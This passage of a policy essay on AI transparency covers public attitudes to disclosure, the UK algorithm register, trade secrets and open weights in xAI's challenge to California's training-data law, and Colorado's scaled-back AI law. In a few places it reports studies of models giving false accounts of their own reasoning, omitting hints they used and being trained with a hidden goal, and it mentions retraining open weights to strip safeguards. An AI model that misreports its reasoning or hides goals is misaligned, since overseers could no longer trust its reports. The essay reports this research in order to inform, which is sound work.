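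Neither the English jurors nor the respondents in the Maryland survey heard the argument about gaming, so it might still lead people to retreat from demanding transparency. Their reaction would depend heavily on how organisers presented the argument. People told only that applicants could fake their savings would be judging a case in which the repayment rate falls to 69%. In a fair briefing, organisers would also describe the applicants who really save, and ask whether the lender should show the rule to an auditor if it doesn't publish it.

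## Would disclosure tell the public anything useful?

Few people read what organisations disclose about AI, and hardly anyone could understand a model's weights, so some critics conclude that disclosure is futile. Members of the public in a study for the UK government doubted that they would read the information themselves but still wanted the government to publish it.

### What 36 people asked the government to publish

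*Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) reports the study, for which the research firm BritainThinks recruited 36 people from across the UK, 32 of whom finished. According to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government body behind the project, the researchers spent more than five hours with participants over three weeks. Participants discussed three uses of software by public bodies: cameras that check number plates in a car park, a system that helps decide where to send police officers, and a program that scores video interviews for a public-sector job.

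Hardly any of the participants had known that public bodies used algorithms. As they learned more, they first wanted a lot of detail, such as the results of pilot studies. Then they thought about when they would look at it, and expected to do so only if something went wrong, such as getting an unfair parking ticket. But they still thought that, in principle, all categories of information should be available to both citizens and experts. One woman was not particularly interested in how an algorithm worked, but thought "the fullest information must be readily available for people to look at".

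In the final sessions, participants designed a two-tier system. The first tier was a short notice telling the people affected what the algorithm does, why the organisation uses it and where to ask questions. It might be a sign at the car park entrance or a line in the job advertisement. The second tier, probably on a website, would be open to anyone who looked for it and cover everything else, including the data, the risks, the companies involved and the failure rates.

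Participants still supported disclosure, but they had become less willing to read the information themselves. They were like a borrower who never opens her bank's report on its error rates but is glad that consumer groups do. A pollster who asked only whether they would read the information could easily mistake their answers for a lack of support for disclosure.

Some participants decided that if they weren't going to read the details, it was more important for experts to have them. But in the second of three phases, when BritainThinks asked everyone what mattered most, 69% chose information for citizens about decisions that directly affect them, and only 9% (three people) chose detailed information for experts.

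Participants did retreat from disclosure itself on one point and, unlike the English jurors, they did so because they feared people would game the system. They felt strongly that the police should withhold the data behind the deployment system, in case criminals used it to work out where officers would not be. Some still worried about this after the researchers explained that it was unlikely. "Once people know the algorithm they can then game it", one participant said.

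Yet participants wanted job applicants to know the criteria the interview software used, partly so that applicants could prepare, which an employer might also call gaming. Participants could probably imagine being the applicant, while in the policing case they imagined being the burglar's victim.

A few also thought organisations should not publicise an algorithm's risks, because this would frighten people. Most put the risks in the second tier, where anxious people could avoid them.

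The participants were diverse but not representative. BritainThinks also did not measure their support for disclosure before and after the sessions, so the study can't show whether that support rose or fell.

### The register that followed

In November 2021 the government published a template that public bodies could fill in and post on its website. The template, now called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, has two tiers. The idea for the tiers came from this study, according to the Central Digital and Data Office's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021). The second tier covers who is responsible for a tool, how it works, how it affects decisions, what data it uses, and its risks.

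The standard became mandatory for central government in 2024. Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 published records as of May 2025. According to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on an OECD website, there were 125 by April 2026, and the government was considering changes to the standard.

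The government adopted the two tiers but not the way participants wanted to receive the first one. Departments comply by publishing both tiers online, so someone who doesn't know that an algorithm affected her has no reason to look. BritainThinks had warned that making information available would do little to inform the public without signs, letters or announcements. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them.

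The duty applies only to central government, as *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) sets out. Local police forces and councils, which would probably run two of the three systems participants discussed, can choose whether to take part.

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) reports that nobody outside a department checks its records and that there is no penalty for leaving them incomplete. It describes a record that two English police forces published in 2022 for a tool to predict domestic abuse. The forces listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. By 2025 they had not added the assessment, and readers could learn only from other sources that the project was on hold.

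### Why model internals inform so few people

The participants' "all categories" were the nine categories of information that BritainThinks showed them, none of which covered model internals. Even "technicalities", which they ranked eighth, was about matters such as accuracy and how often somebody checks the system. Publishing code and weights would be a much bigger step, though most people would learn much less from it.

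A bank's scoring formula might multiply an applicant's income, debts and past defaults each by a weight and add up the results. An applicant who had the formula could check her own refusal with a calculator. A large language model also multiplies numbers by weights, but it has billions of them. Reading 100 billion weights aloud at one per second would take about 3,200 years. The listener would still understand nothing about the model, because a single weight rarely has a meaning of its own, unlike the weight on debts in the bank's formula.

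The source code is far shorter, and a programmer could read it. But it mostly specifies how the computer combines the weights and adjusts them during training, and it doesn't show what the model learned. Suppose two banks train the same program on their own past loan decisions, and the managers of one bank were prejudiced. The code will be identical, but the two models will treat applicants differently.

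Interpretability researchers try to work out what the weights do. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more readable approximation of it, with components that each tend to respond to a recognisable idea, and traced how these components influenced one another. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, components for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced those components with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model identified the state as an intermediate step.

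The researchers also found that a model can give a false account of its own workings. Claude added 36 and 59 by two parallel routes, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

These methods gave the team satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only part of what the model did. Interpreting a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. Tools have improved since, but tracing some steps in some answers is very different from listing everything a model has learned or proving that it will never behave dangerously.

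Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can omit things that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of the cases where it used one to reach its answer, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. If a developer published such reasoning, people could read it but should not fully trust it.

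Information about a model's internals that would be useless to almost everybody can still help a few specialists find a serious problem. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. With only four teams, the result is suggestive at best, and it doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

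### The case that disclosure is futile

The futility argument also covers plain-English documents, because people rarely read those either. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandatory disclosure has failed in many fields, and that legislators keep choosing it because it looks cheap and offends few people.

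Even people who read a disclosure may not be able to use it. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) argue that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and that understanding it is of little use if they can't change it. A loan applicant could learn exactly why a lender's formula is unfair and still have nowhere else to borrow. Ananny and Crawford add that an organisation can hide what matters by releasing too much information.

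Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that an expert often can't predict from source code what a program will do in every case, and can't be sure that the organisation used the code it published. They therefore propose that an agency publish a cryptographic commitment before it makes any decisions. This string of characters, computed from the program, conceals the program's contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them. The agency can later use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed program produced a particular decision, without revealing how the program works.

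An applicant in a visa lottery could use a proof from officials to verify that they had applied the rule they committed to. She would not know whether the rule was fair, so someone she trusts would still need to examine it. Such proofs are a good reason not to rely on publishing code, but the commitment and the proof are themselves disclosures.

Disclosure may also make people trust systems that don't deserve it, because people browsing a well-designed AI register can't tell what is missing from it. BritainThinks' participants admired Helsinki's register for its simple layout and wanted one like it. But Cath and Jansen found that the Helsinki and Amsterdam registers mostly covered uncontroversial municipal tools and excluded sensitive areas such as welfare fraud and predictive policing (discussed in Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026, *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*).

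### Can experts read on the public's behalf?

Low readership matters less if one reader can act for many. Suppose 100,000 people apply to a bank for loans, and one in 1,000 looks at its published error rates. That makes 100 readers. If one of them is a journalist who notices that the bank wrongly refuses far more women than men, all the applicants could benefit. BritainThinks' participants expected experts to do this for them.

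Pi and colleagues cite a 2025 Amnesty International UK investigation of police algorithms that drew on records from the UK register. The investigation was also their source for the news that the domestic abuse tool was on hold. Amnesty had to learn this elsewhere because the police had not updated what they had published.

Evidence from the Netherlands is less encouraging. Nieuwenhuizen's *Algorithm Registers* (2025) reported that watchdogs and oversight authorities, who should be reading the Dutch registers on the public's behalf, did not find them useful. According to Peljto and colleagues' summary of that research, more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and only 5% of entries included an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. Australian government departments have had to publish statements on their use of AI since February 2025, but many of these statements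 are hard to find or contain little of substance, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

Watchdogs need useful information as well as the right to see it. A one-paragraph description of an AI tool's purpose gives a journalist little to investigate, but error rates for different groups or a record of past failures might lead to a story. Auditors can learn more than journalists if the law gives them access to unpublished material.

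Disclosure can also do some good even if nobody reads it. Nieuwenhuizen found signs that filling in a register entry makes officials think about whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how to manage its risks. She calls the registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". A confidential form might have the same effect, though officials would probably take less care if they knew no outsider could ever see it.

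Abiri (2026) offers another reply to the futility argument in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*. Abiri argues that people accept an institution's power over them when they can follow its reasons and challenge its decisions, which doesn't require anyone to analyse every output. When an organisation can't feasibly explain individual decisions, it could publish stable principles for what its system will and won't do, and offer people a review with a proper response. A rejected job applicant would then get something she could use even if nobody could interpret the model that rejected her. But if the reviewer can't find out why the model made its decision either, the review may amount to a fresh human decision, which is slow and expensive.

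### Do explanations improve trust or judgement?

Some disclosures are aimed at one person, such as a student who wants to know how a program calculated her grade. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested such disclosures with 103 students on an online course. The students marked one another's work, and an algorithm adjusted the marks to produce a final grade. One group saw only their grade, a second also read how the algorithm worked, and a third got that explanation plus the original marks and the details of the calculation.

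Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the explanation. But the extra details in the third version lowered their trust again. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of information made no difference. The experiment was small and is now old, but it suggests that explanations matter most to people with a grievance, much as BritainThinks' participants expected.

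Trust is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) gave people "placebic" explanations, which had the form of a reason but no real content, and people trusted the system about as much as with real ones. If people trust a system because of an empty explanation, a company can use one to reassure customers about a bad system.

Two studies suggest that explanations don't always help people notice when an AI is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to predict apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were better at anticipating its predictions but worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that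 explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

Explanations are more useful when they make an answer easier to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with an AI that was sometimes wrong. On difficult mazes, participants who got an explanation were less likely to accept the AI's wrong answers, because checking the suggested route was much easier than solving the maze. On easy mazes, explanations made little difference because people could solve them on their own.

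A loan applicant who learns that the bank counted a debt she has already repaid can check this against her own records without understanding the rest of the system. Telling a patient which pixels in a scan influenced her diagnosis gives her nothing she can check.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments across many kinds of task and found that whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. But most experiments of this kind measure whether people make better decisions with an AI's help, not whether someone who has already received a decision can use the explanation to get a mistake corrected. Correcting mistakes is the main reason for giving a refused borrower an explanation.

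### Does futility make people want less disclosure?

Evidence that disclosure doesn't help doesn't show that people stop wanting it. BritainThinks' participants accepted an important part of the futility argument, that they would seldom read the information, but still wanted it published. In Geneva, a briefing on the limits of explanations did not cause demand for them to collapse.

The English jurors provide the best evidence that futility can change people's choices. They gave up medical explanations partly because they thought patients could do little with them, but they also gained accuracy in return. Those explanations were meant for individual patients, and a journalist couldn't read thousands of them on everyone's behalf as she could a hospital's error rates. People may therefore find the futility argument more persuasive against explanations than against publishing facts about a system.

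Researchers could test this by telling a random half of a sample how few people read disclosures, then asking everyone whether companies should have to publish their safety tests. If support was lower in the informed half, they could test whether it recovered when people learned that an independent watchdog would read the results.

Strong public demand does not show that a disclosure is useful. A bad register can easily satisfy people who want information to be available but don't plan to read it, because they won't notice what is missing. The police record on domestic abuse was public for three years without its promised impact assessment, and anyone who knew only that the record existed might have assumed that nothing was wrong.

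## When do trade secrets and security justify withholding?

Trade secrets and security can both justify keeping a frontier model's weights private, and security can justify keeping quiet about a flaw until it is fixed. Neither is a good reason to withhold summaries of test results, incident reports, or a notice that an organisation uses AI.

Companies often cite trade secrets and security together, but trade secret law protects the business that owns the information, while withholding for security protects strangers, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack with an AI's help. A company can give up its own secrets, as Meta did when it let anyone download its Llama 2 model in 2023, but it has no right to accept a risk on behalf of strangers. Money can also make up for a lost trade secret, but it can rarely make up for the harm from a serious attack.

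### What counts as a trade secret?

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't easily find it out by proper means.

A bank's scoring formula would probably qualify as a trade secret if few employees can see it and a rival could use it to choose better borrowers. The bank's use of software to score applications probably wouldn't, since many banks do the same and a rival would gain nothing from knowing it.

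The law protects secrets only against improper methods such as theft, bribery and breach of confidence. A competitor may work out a secret by studying the product. Companies can learn a lot about a chatbot by training their own model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Elon Musk replied that "generally all the AI companies" do it and, when pressed, "partly", according to AI Law Wiki's *AI & Law News for April 30, 2026* (2026). Distillation may still break a chatbot's terms of service. Anthropic had blocked OpenAI and xAI from using its models for violating its terms.

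Employees can also take secrets with them when they leave. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are turning to trade secret lawsuits against competitors and former staff, partly because other kinds of intellectual property give them little protection.

### What would a rival gain?

A rival would gain most from a model's weights, because anyone who has them can run the finished model without paying to train it. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts.

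A training recipe would save a rival less. It might specify how to mix text with images, or which data to hold back for the final stage. The rival would still have to pay for computing, but it could avoid repeating failed experiments.

A list of data sources is worth less to a rival than the data itself, because the rival would still have to collect the data and work out how to use it, but the list could still be valuable. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI gives the example of a legal AI. Most developers would think to use rulings from the courts' own websites. A developer that also used less obvious sources, or assembled a private collection of legal briefs, might build a better model, and its rivals could copy the idea as soon as they learned of it. xAI says that knowing the size of its datasets and how it cleans them would also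 help competitors find gaps in their own training.

Secrecy gives companies a reason to look for better methods. Suppose a developer spends $50 million finding a better mix of data, which then earns it an extra $10 million a month until its rivals catch up. If they take a year, it makes a profit of $70 million. If it has to publish the mix and they catch up in three months, it loses $20 million, so it would have been better off not doing the research.

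But the argument depends on how much a disclosure helps the rivals. In this example the developer breaks even after five months. If it publishes a vague summary that lets rivals catch up in 11 months instead of 12, it still makes $60 million and has nearly as much reason to do the research. Secrecy also has a drawback, because everyone else has to wait longer for the better method.

### xAI's challenge to California's law

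California has been testing this argument in court. Its law AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, how many data points they contain, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence, but has no exemption for trade secrets.

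xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported, and made three claims:

- By destroying its trade secrets without compensation, California would be taking its property, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids.
- By making it publish the summary, California would be compelling it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment.
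- The law is too vague, because it doesn't define "dataset" or specify how detailed a summary has to be.

The property claim has a precedent in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, in which the Supreme Court decided in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment. But Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, doubts that a high-level summary would reveal any trade secrets. If xAI has invented a clever way to filter data, it can disclose that it filters its data without disclosing how. Hattingh adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries, and that it would be highly unusual for information that general to be a trade secret.

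Even if a summary revealed a secret, a court would weigh the damage to xAI against the law's public purpose and ask whether xAI could reasonably have expected the information to stay protected. California can argue that disclosure is a condition of doing business there, which companies are free to refuse. That argument is less convincing for older models, because the law covers everything released since 2022 and a company can't undo a past release.

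On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge to it continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had not shown that its own were. The company had admitted that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use", and never alleged that its datasets were unique or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

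A company protecting a secret has a reason to be vague about it. But courts can receive evidence in confidence, so xAI could later describe a specific secret to the judge without publishing it.

xAI came closer to winning on free speech. The judge thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which US states have more power to regulate than political speech. California therefore had to show that its law directly advanced a substantial public interest and went no further than necessary. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries, but the evidence did not yet show whether the law went further than it needed to. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point. The vagueness claim failed for the time being, partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty.

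xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judges heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused his part of the case until the appeals court rules. California told the appeals court that xAI still hadn't identified a secret it would have to publish. xAI replied that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. One of the appeals judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

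The appeal is only about whether to suspend the law for now, but the judges' reasons could affect other laws. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a ruling that AB 2013 destroys trade secrets would probably do little damage to other AI transparency laws, while a broad free speech ruling could threaten nearly any law that requires disclosure. The judges could also suspend only part of the law. In November 2026, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

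xAI's opponents make one argument that proves less than it seems to. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), which filed a brief with other groups, points out that xAI has already complied without apparent harm to its business. But xAI posted only a limited summary, which it says contains no secrets, so its experience can't show what would happen if California demanded more.

The published summaries are very general. OpenAI's describes broad groups of sources, such as public material, data from partners and information from users. An illustrator could not use such a summary to find out whether a company had trained a model on her drawings, though it might give her a dataset and a range of dates to check. A more detailed list would be more useful to her, but also to xAI's rivals.

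### When secrecy hides wrongdoing

Some of what companies want to keep secret may be illegal. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project notes that researchers have found sexual images of children in AI training datasets. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), AI researchers supporting the California law told the appeals court that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, copyrighted material, and contamination with test questions.

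A lender could keep its loan approval formula secret to hide discrimination. But it can publish its refusal rates by race or sex without revealing the formula, so protecting a trade secret doesn't justify withholding those rates.

Courts and regulators already have ways of examining secrets without publishing them. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that the customer was entitled to know which personal data Dun & Bradstreet had used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because it would not be an intelligible explanation.

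If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. The judges also ruled that EU countries can't have a general rule that trade secrets override the customer's right to an explanation.

In US courts, protective orders let the other side's lawyers inspect confidential evidence but restrict how they may use it. xAI cites one from *Tremblay v. OpenAI* as proof that courts treat training data as a trade secret. The citation is reasonable, but the order also shows that a court can protect a secret while letting opponents examine it.

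Confidential review has two weaknesses. First, information can leak. A majority of respondents in the Maryland survey found this concern convincing, though most still favoured disclosure to the government. Second, somebody has to know there is a problem before a court will look into it. An illustrator who doesn't know that a company used her drawings won't sue. A public summary can alert people like her, and a court can then examine the details in private.

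### Why security is different

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, close a criminal's account, and repair a faulty safeguard for everyone at once. It loses that control when it releases the weights, because people can then run copies in private and retrain them to ignore the safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that a developer cannot withdraw every copy or ensure that all of them get a safety update.

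Controlling who has a model's weights is hard. In March 2023, somebody leaked the weights of a language model that Meta had been sharing only with approved applicants. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down. That July, it released the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

Theft has the same result as a release, except that the thief may be the only outsider with a copy. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 27 minutes. The thief would need powerful computers to run the model, but not the money, data or expertise that went into training it. Distillation also spreads a model's capabilities, though usually less completely, and the developer can at least limit how many requests each customer sends.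 In April 2026 the US government said it would share information with American AI companies about foreign distillation.

Publishing a model's weaknesses can also help attackers, but keeping them secret is useful only for a while. Suppose a researcher finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards, and attackers have a 5% chance each week of finding it independently. If the developer needs four weeks to fix the flaw and everybody keeps quiet, attackers have a 19% chance of finding it before it is fixed. If the researcher publishes the method on the first day, attackers can use it for all four weeks.

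But if the developer uses the silence to avoid fixing the flaw, attackers have a 93% chance of finding it within a year. So security researchers commonly report a flaw to the developer privately and set a date for publishing it.

This practice works less well for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Some people will never install the fix, and attackers can keep the old version. Publishing the flaw would warn honest users but also give attackers a method that works on unpatched copies indefinitely.

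### The case for open weights

Open weights can also make models safer, because people are more likely to find a model's flaws when more of them can study it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists testing for vulnerabilities among the benefits of open weights, and adds that researchers understand a model better if they also have its code, training data and documentation. In the auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues, only the teams with access to the weights and training data found the model's hidden goal.

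Open models also let people who could never afford to train a model adapt one to their own language or work. Technology companies make a similar case in a 2026 letter published by Nvidia, a copy of which Microsoft (2026) posted. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* compares open weights to open-source software, which large companies and the US military rely on. These companies have an interest in the outcome, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run their own models. Companies that sell access to closed models have the opposite interest, because the security argument also protects them from competition.

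Some of the benefits of outside scrutiny don't require a public release. A developer could let selected researchers examine the weights on its own computers, under rules against copying them. But the developer would be choosing its own examiners unless a regulator or another independent body chose them.

Another argument is that many open-weight models are already available, so withholding one more may achieve little. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* reports that since 2023 the number of open models has grown faster than the number of closed ones, and that the performance gap between them has narrowed. If criminals can already download an equally useful model, keeping another one private won't protect anybody.

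The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* says there is now broad agreement that the right measure is marginal risk, which is how much a release adds to a danger compared with what people can already get from other models or technologies. This measure is sensible for one release but can mislead over a long series. Suppose each new open model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its own release adds little, but after ten releases attackers have a model that is 63% more useful. A regulator would need to look at the whole series as well as each release.

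The argument from availability is also weakest for the most capable closed models, because no open model can yet do everything they can. A developer might reasonably keep such a model's weights private until open models catch up, then release them if nobody has found serious misuse of the open models.

### How far each argument reaches

| Disclosure | Trade secret argument | Security argument |
|---|---|---|
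| Notice that an organisation uses AI | Weak | Weak |
| Summary of safety-test results | Weak | Weak, if it leaves out working attacks |
| Incident report | Weak | Weak, except for details of an unfixed flaw |
| High-level summary of training data | Weak | Weak |
| Full list of data sources, or the training recipe | Strong | Moderate |
| Details of an unfixed flaw | Moderate | Strong until users have the fix |
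| Weights of a closed frontier model | Strong | Strong until open models match it |

xAI itself provides some of the best evidence that test results are not much of a trade secret. In its court papers, it says that it publishes information about how its models perform, including tests for political bias, to win consumers' confidence. It contrasts those results with details of its data, which it considers useful only to competitors. A rival that reads a test score learns how good a model is but not how to build one.

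A company could still lose customers over a bad score, which gives it a commercial motive for secrecy. But those customers would leave because they had learned something true about the product, and informing them is one purpose of publishing the results. A hospital choosing between two models would want to know that one had failed a safety test.

In an incident report, a company can say that its chatbot revealed one customer's address to another without describing the exact requests that caused it. If the flaw still exists, the company can disclose the incident at once and publish the technical details after fixing the flaw. Regulators should get the details immediately, because they may need to warn other companies whose models have the same weakness.

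A full list of data sources is a harder case. Outsiders could use it to look for illegal material and to judge whether somebody might have planted harmful text in the data, a risk Hattingh mentions, but an attacker could use the same list to decide where to plant such text. Showing the full list to an auditor and a summary to the public would reduce that danger and protect the developer from rivals.

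Notices of AI use give competitors and attackers little useful information. There may be narrow exceptions, such as a fraud investigation that would fail if the suspect knew about it, but these justify delaying some notices, not abolishing them.

### Would the public change its mind about open weights?

A search found no surveys that asked the public about open weights both before and after hearing the risks. The idea that security concerns lead people to drop their support for disclosure is therefore untested for model weights.

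Other evidence is only indirect. Verasight found 89% support for publishing safety-test results, but the question didn't cover weights or mention any risk. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites a poll in which AI experts were split on whether to ban future open-source models that people could use to create weapons of mass destruction. That poll didn't measure public opinion, and it asked about banning only the most dangerous models, which is much narrower than asking whether developers in general should release weights.

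The closest evidence from the public comes from the BritainThinks study, whose participants wanted the police to withhold data that might show burglars where officers would not be. They changed their minds about that detail but still wanted the police to publish other facts about the system. People might react the same way to model weights. The Australian jurors, however, cited security as a reason to encourage open-source software. They were thinking about medical systems, where an undiscovered fault is probably a bigger worry than a criminal obtaining a copy of the software.

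A good experiment would ask separately about disclosing model weights, unfixed flaws and test summaries. Researchers could randomly assign people to receive the security argument against openness, the argument that openness helps outsiders find flaws, both, or neither. If people follow the security argument, it should lower support for releasing weights but not for publishing test summaries. If support for both falls, the security argument may simply have frightened people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point fall, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group.

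They would also have to explain what weights are without taking sides. "Open source" sounds friendly, and many people may not realise it can mean letting anyone run a model in private. "Releasing a dangerous AI" would bias answers the other way. A neutral question would describe a particular model and explain what people could do with a copy and whether similar models are already free to download.

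## Did Colorado's lawmakers follow the public when they cut disclosure duties?

There is no good evidence that Coloradans wanted less disclosure when their legislators cut the duties in the state's AI law in May 2026. Companies had complained for two years about the cost of complying, and three attempts at a compromise had dragged on since the law passed in 2024. Politicians and lobbyists justified the cuts by citing business concerns, liability and the need for a deal.

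### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that make, or play a substantial part in, decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. If an employer bought a program that ranks job applicants, both the employer and the program's developer would have had duties under the law.

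The developer had to give the employer documents describing the program's purpose, limitations, and type of training data, and how the developer had tested it for performance and bias. If the developer discovered that the program had probably discriminated against people, it had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and every employer it knew was using the program.

The employer had to complete a yearly impact assessment covering the risk of discrimination, the data that went into the program, and any measures of its performance. Both companies also had to state on their websites what kinds of high-risk systems they made or used and how they managed the risk of discrimination.

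Applicants would have received a notice before the decision, with a plain-language description of the program. Rejected applicants would also have been entitled to the "principal reason or reasons" for the decision, including how and how much the program contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. They could have corrected wrong data and appealed, to a human if technically feasible.

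Disclosure would have been tiered. The public would have seen only the website statements, while the employer received the technical documents. The attorney general could have demanded those documents and the impact assessments, but nobody could then have used the state's open records law to get them from that office.

Three of these duties would have revealed something about how a system worked: the reasons for a rejection, the developer's documents on testing, and the impact assessment. None covered source code or weights. Developers could withhold trade secrets and anything that would create a security risk for them. Deployers could also withhold trade secrets, but had to tell the consumer they were doing so and on what basis.

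### Two years of delay

Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024. Almost immediately, he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, signed a letter promising to change it, citing the tech industry's concerns, according to KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026).

Rodriguez tried to amend the law in the spring of 2025 but dropped his bill when few people backed it. He tried again at a special session in August with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025), which he called the Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act. It would have abolished the annual impact assessments but given everyone affected by a decision a list of the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the system's output. That is more than either the 2024 law or its replacement required, though a rejected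 applicant might not be able to tell from the list which characteristics counted against her.

Colorado's strongest proposal for explaining decisions failed because of a dispute about a separate issue. The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) reports that the dispute was over who would be liable when a system broke the law. The legislature kept the bill's number but turned it into a delay, from February to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to Werner's *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (2024).

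In October 2025 Polis convened a working group of business, technology, education, labour and civil-rights representatives. The group worked "out of the public eye", according to Clark Hill's *Colorado Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial Colorado AI Act* (2026). On 17 March 2026 Polis announced that the group had unanimously agreed on a framework. The framework would remove audit requirements and concentrate on notices, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Law to Target Transparency Under Gov. Polis Rewrite* (2026).

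xAI sued Colorado on 9 April, arguing that the 2024 law was unconstitutionally vague, and the US Department of Justice joined the case. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that on 27 April a federal court issued a temporary restraining order blocking enforcement. KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement* (2026) describes something milder, in which the judge agreed to delay the case at the request of both xAI and Weiser. Either way, nobody was going to enforce the law on schedule, because Weiser confirmed that he would not do so that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026).

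The lawsuit gave legislators another reason to act quickly, but it can't have caused the main cuts, because the working group had agreed on its framework three weeks earlier. The replacement bill passed less than two weeks after its introduction, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed it on 14 May, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

### What the replacement dropped and kept

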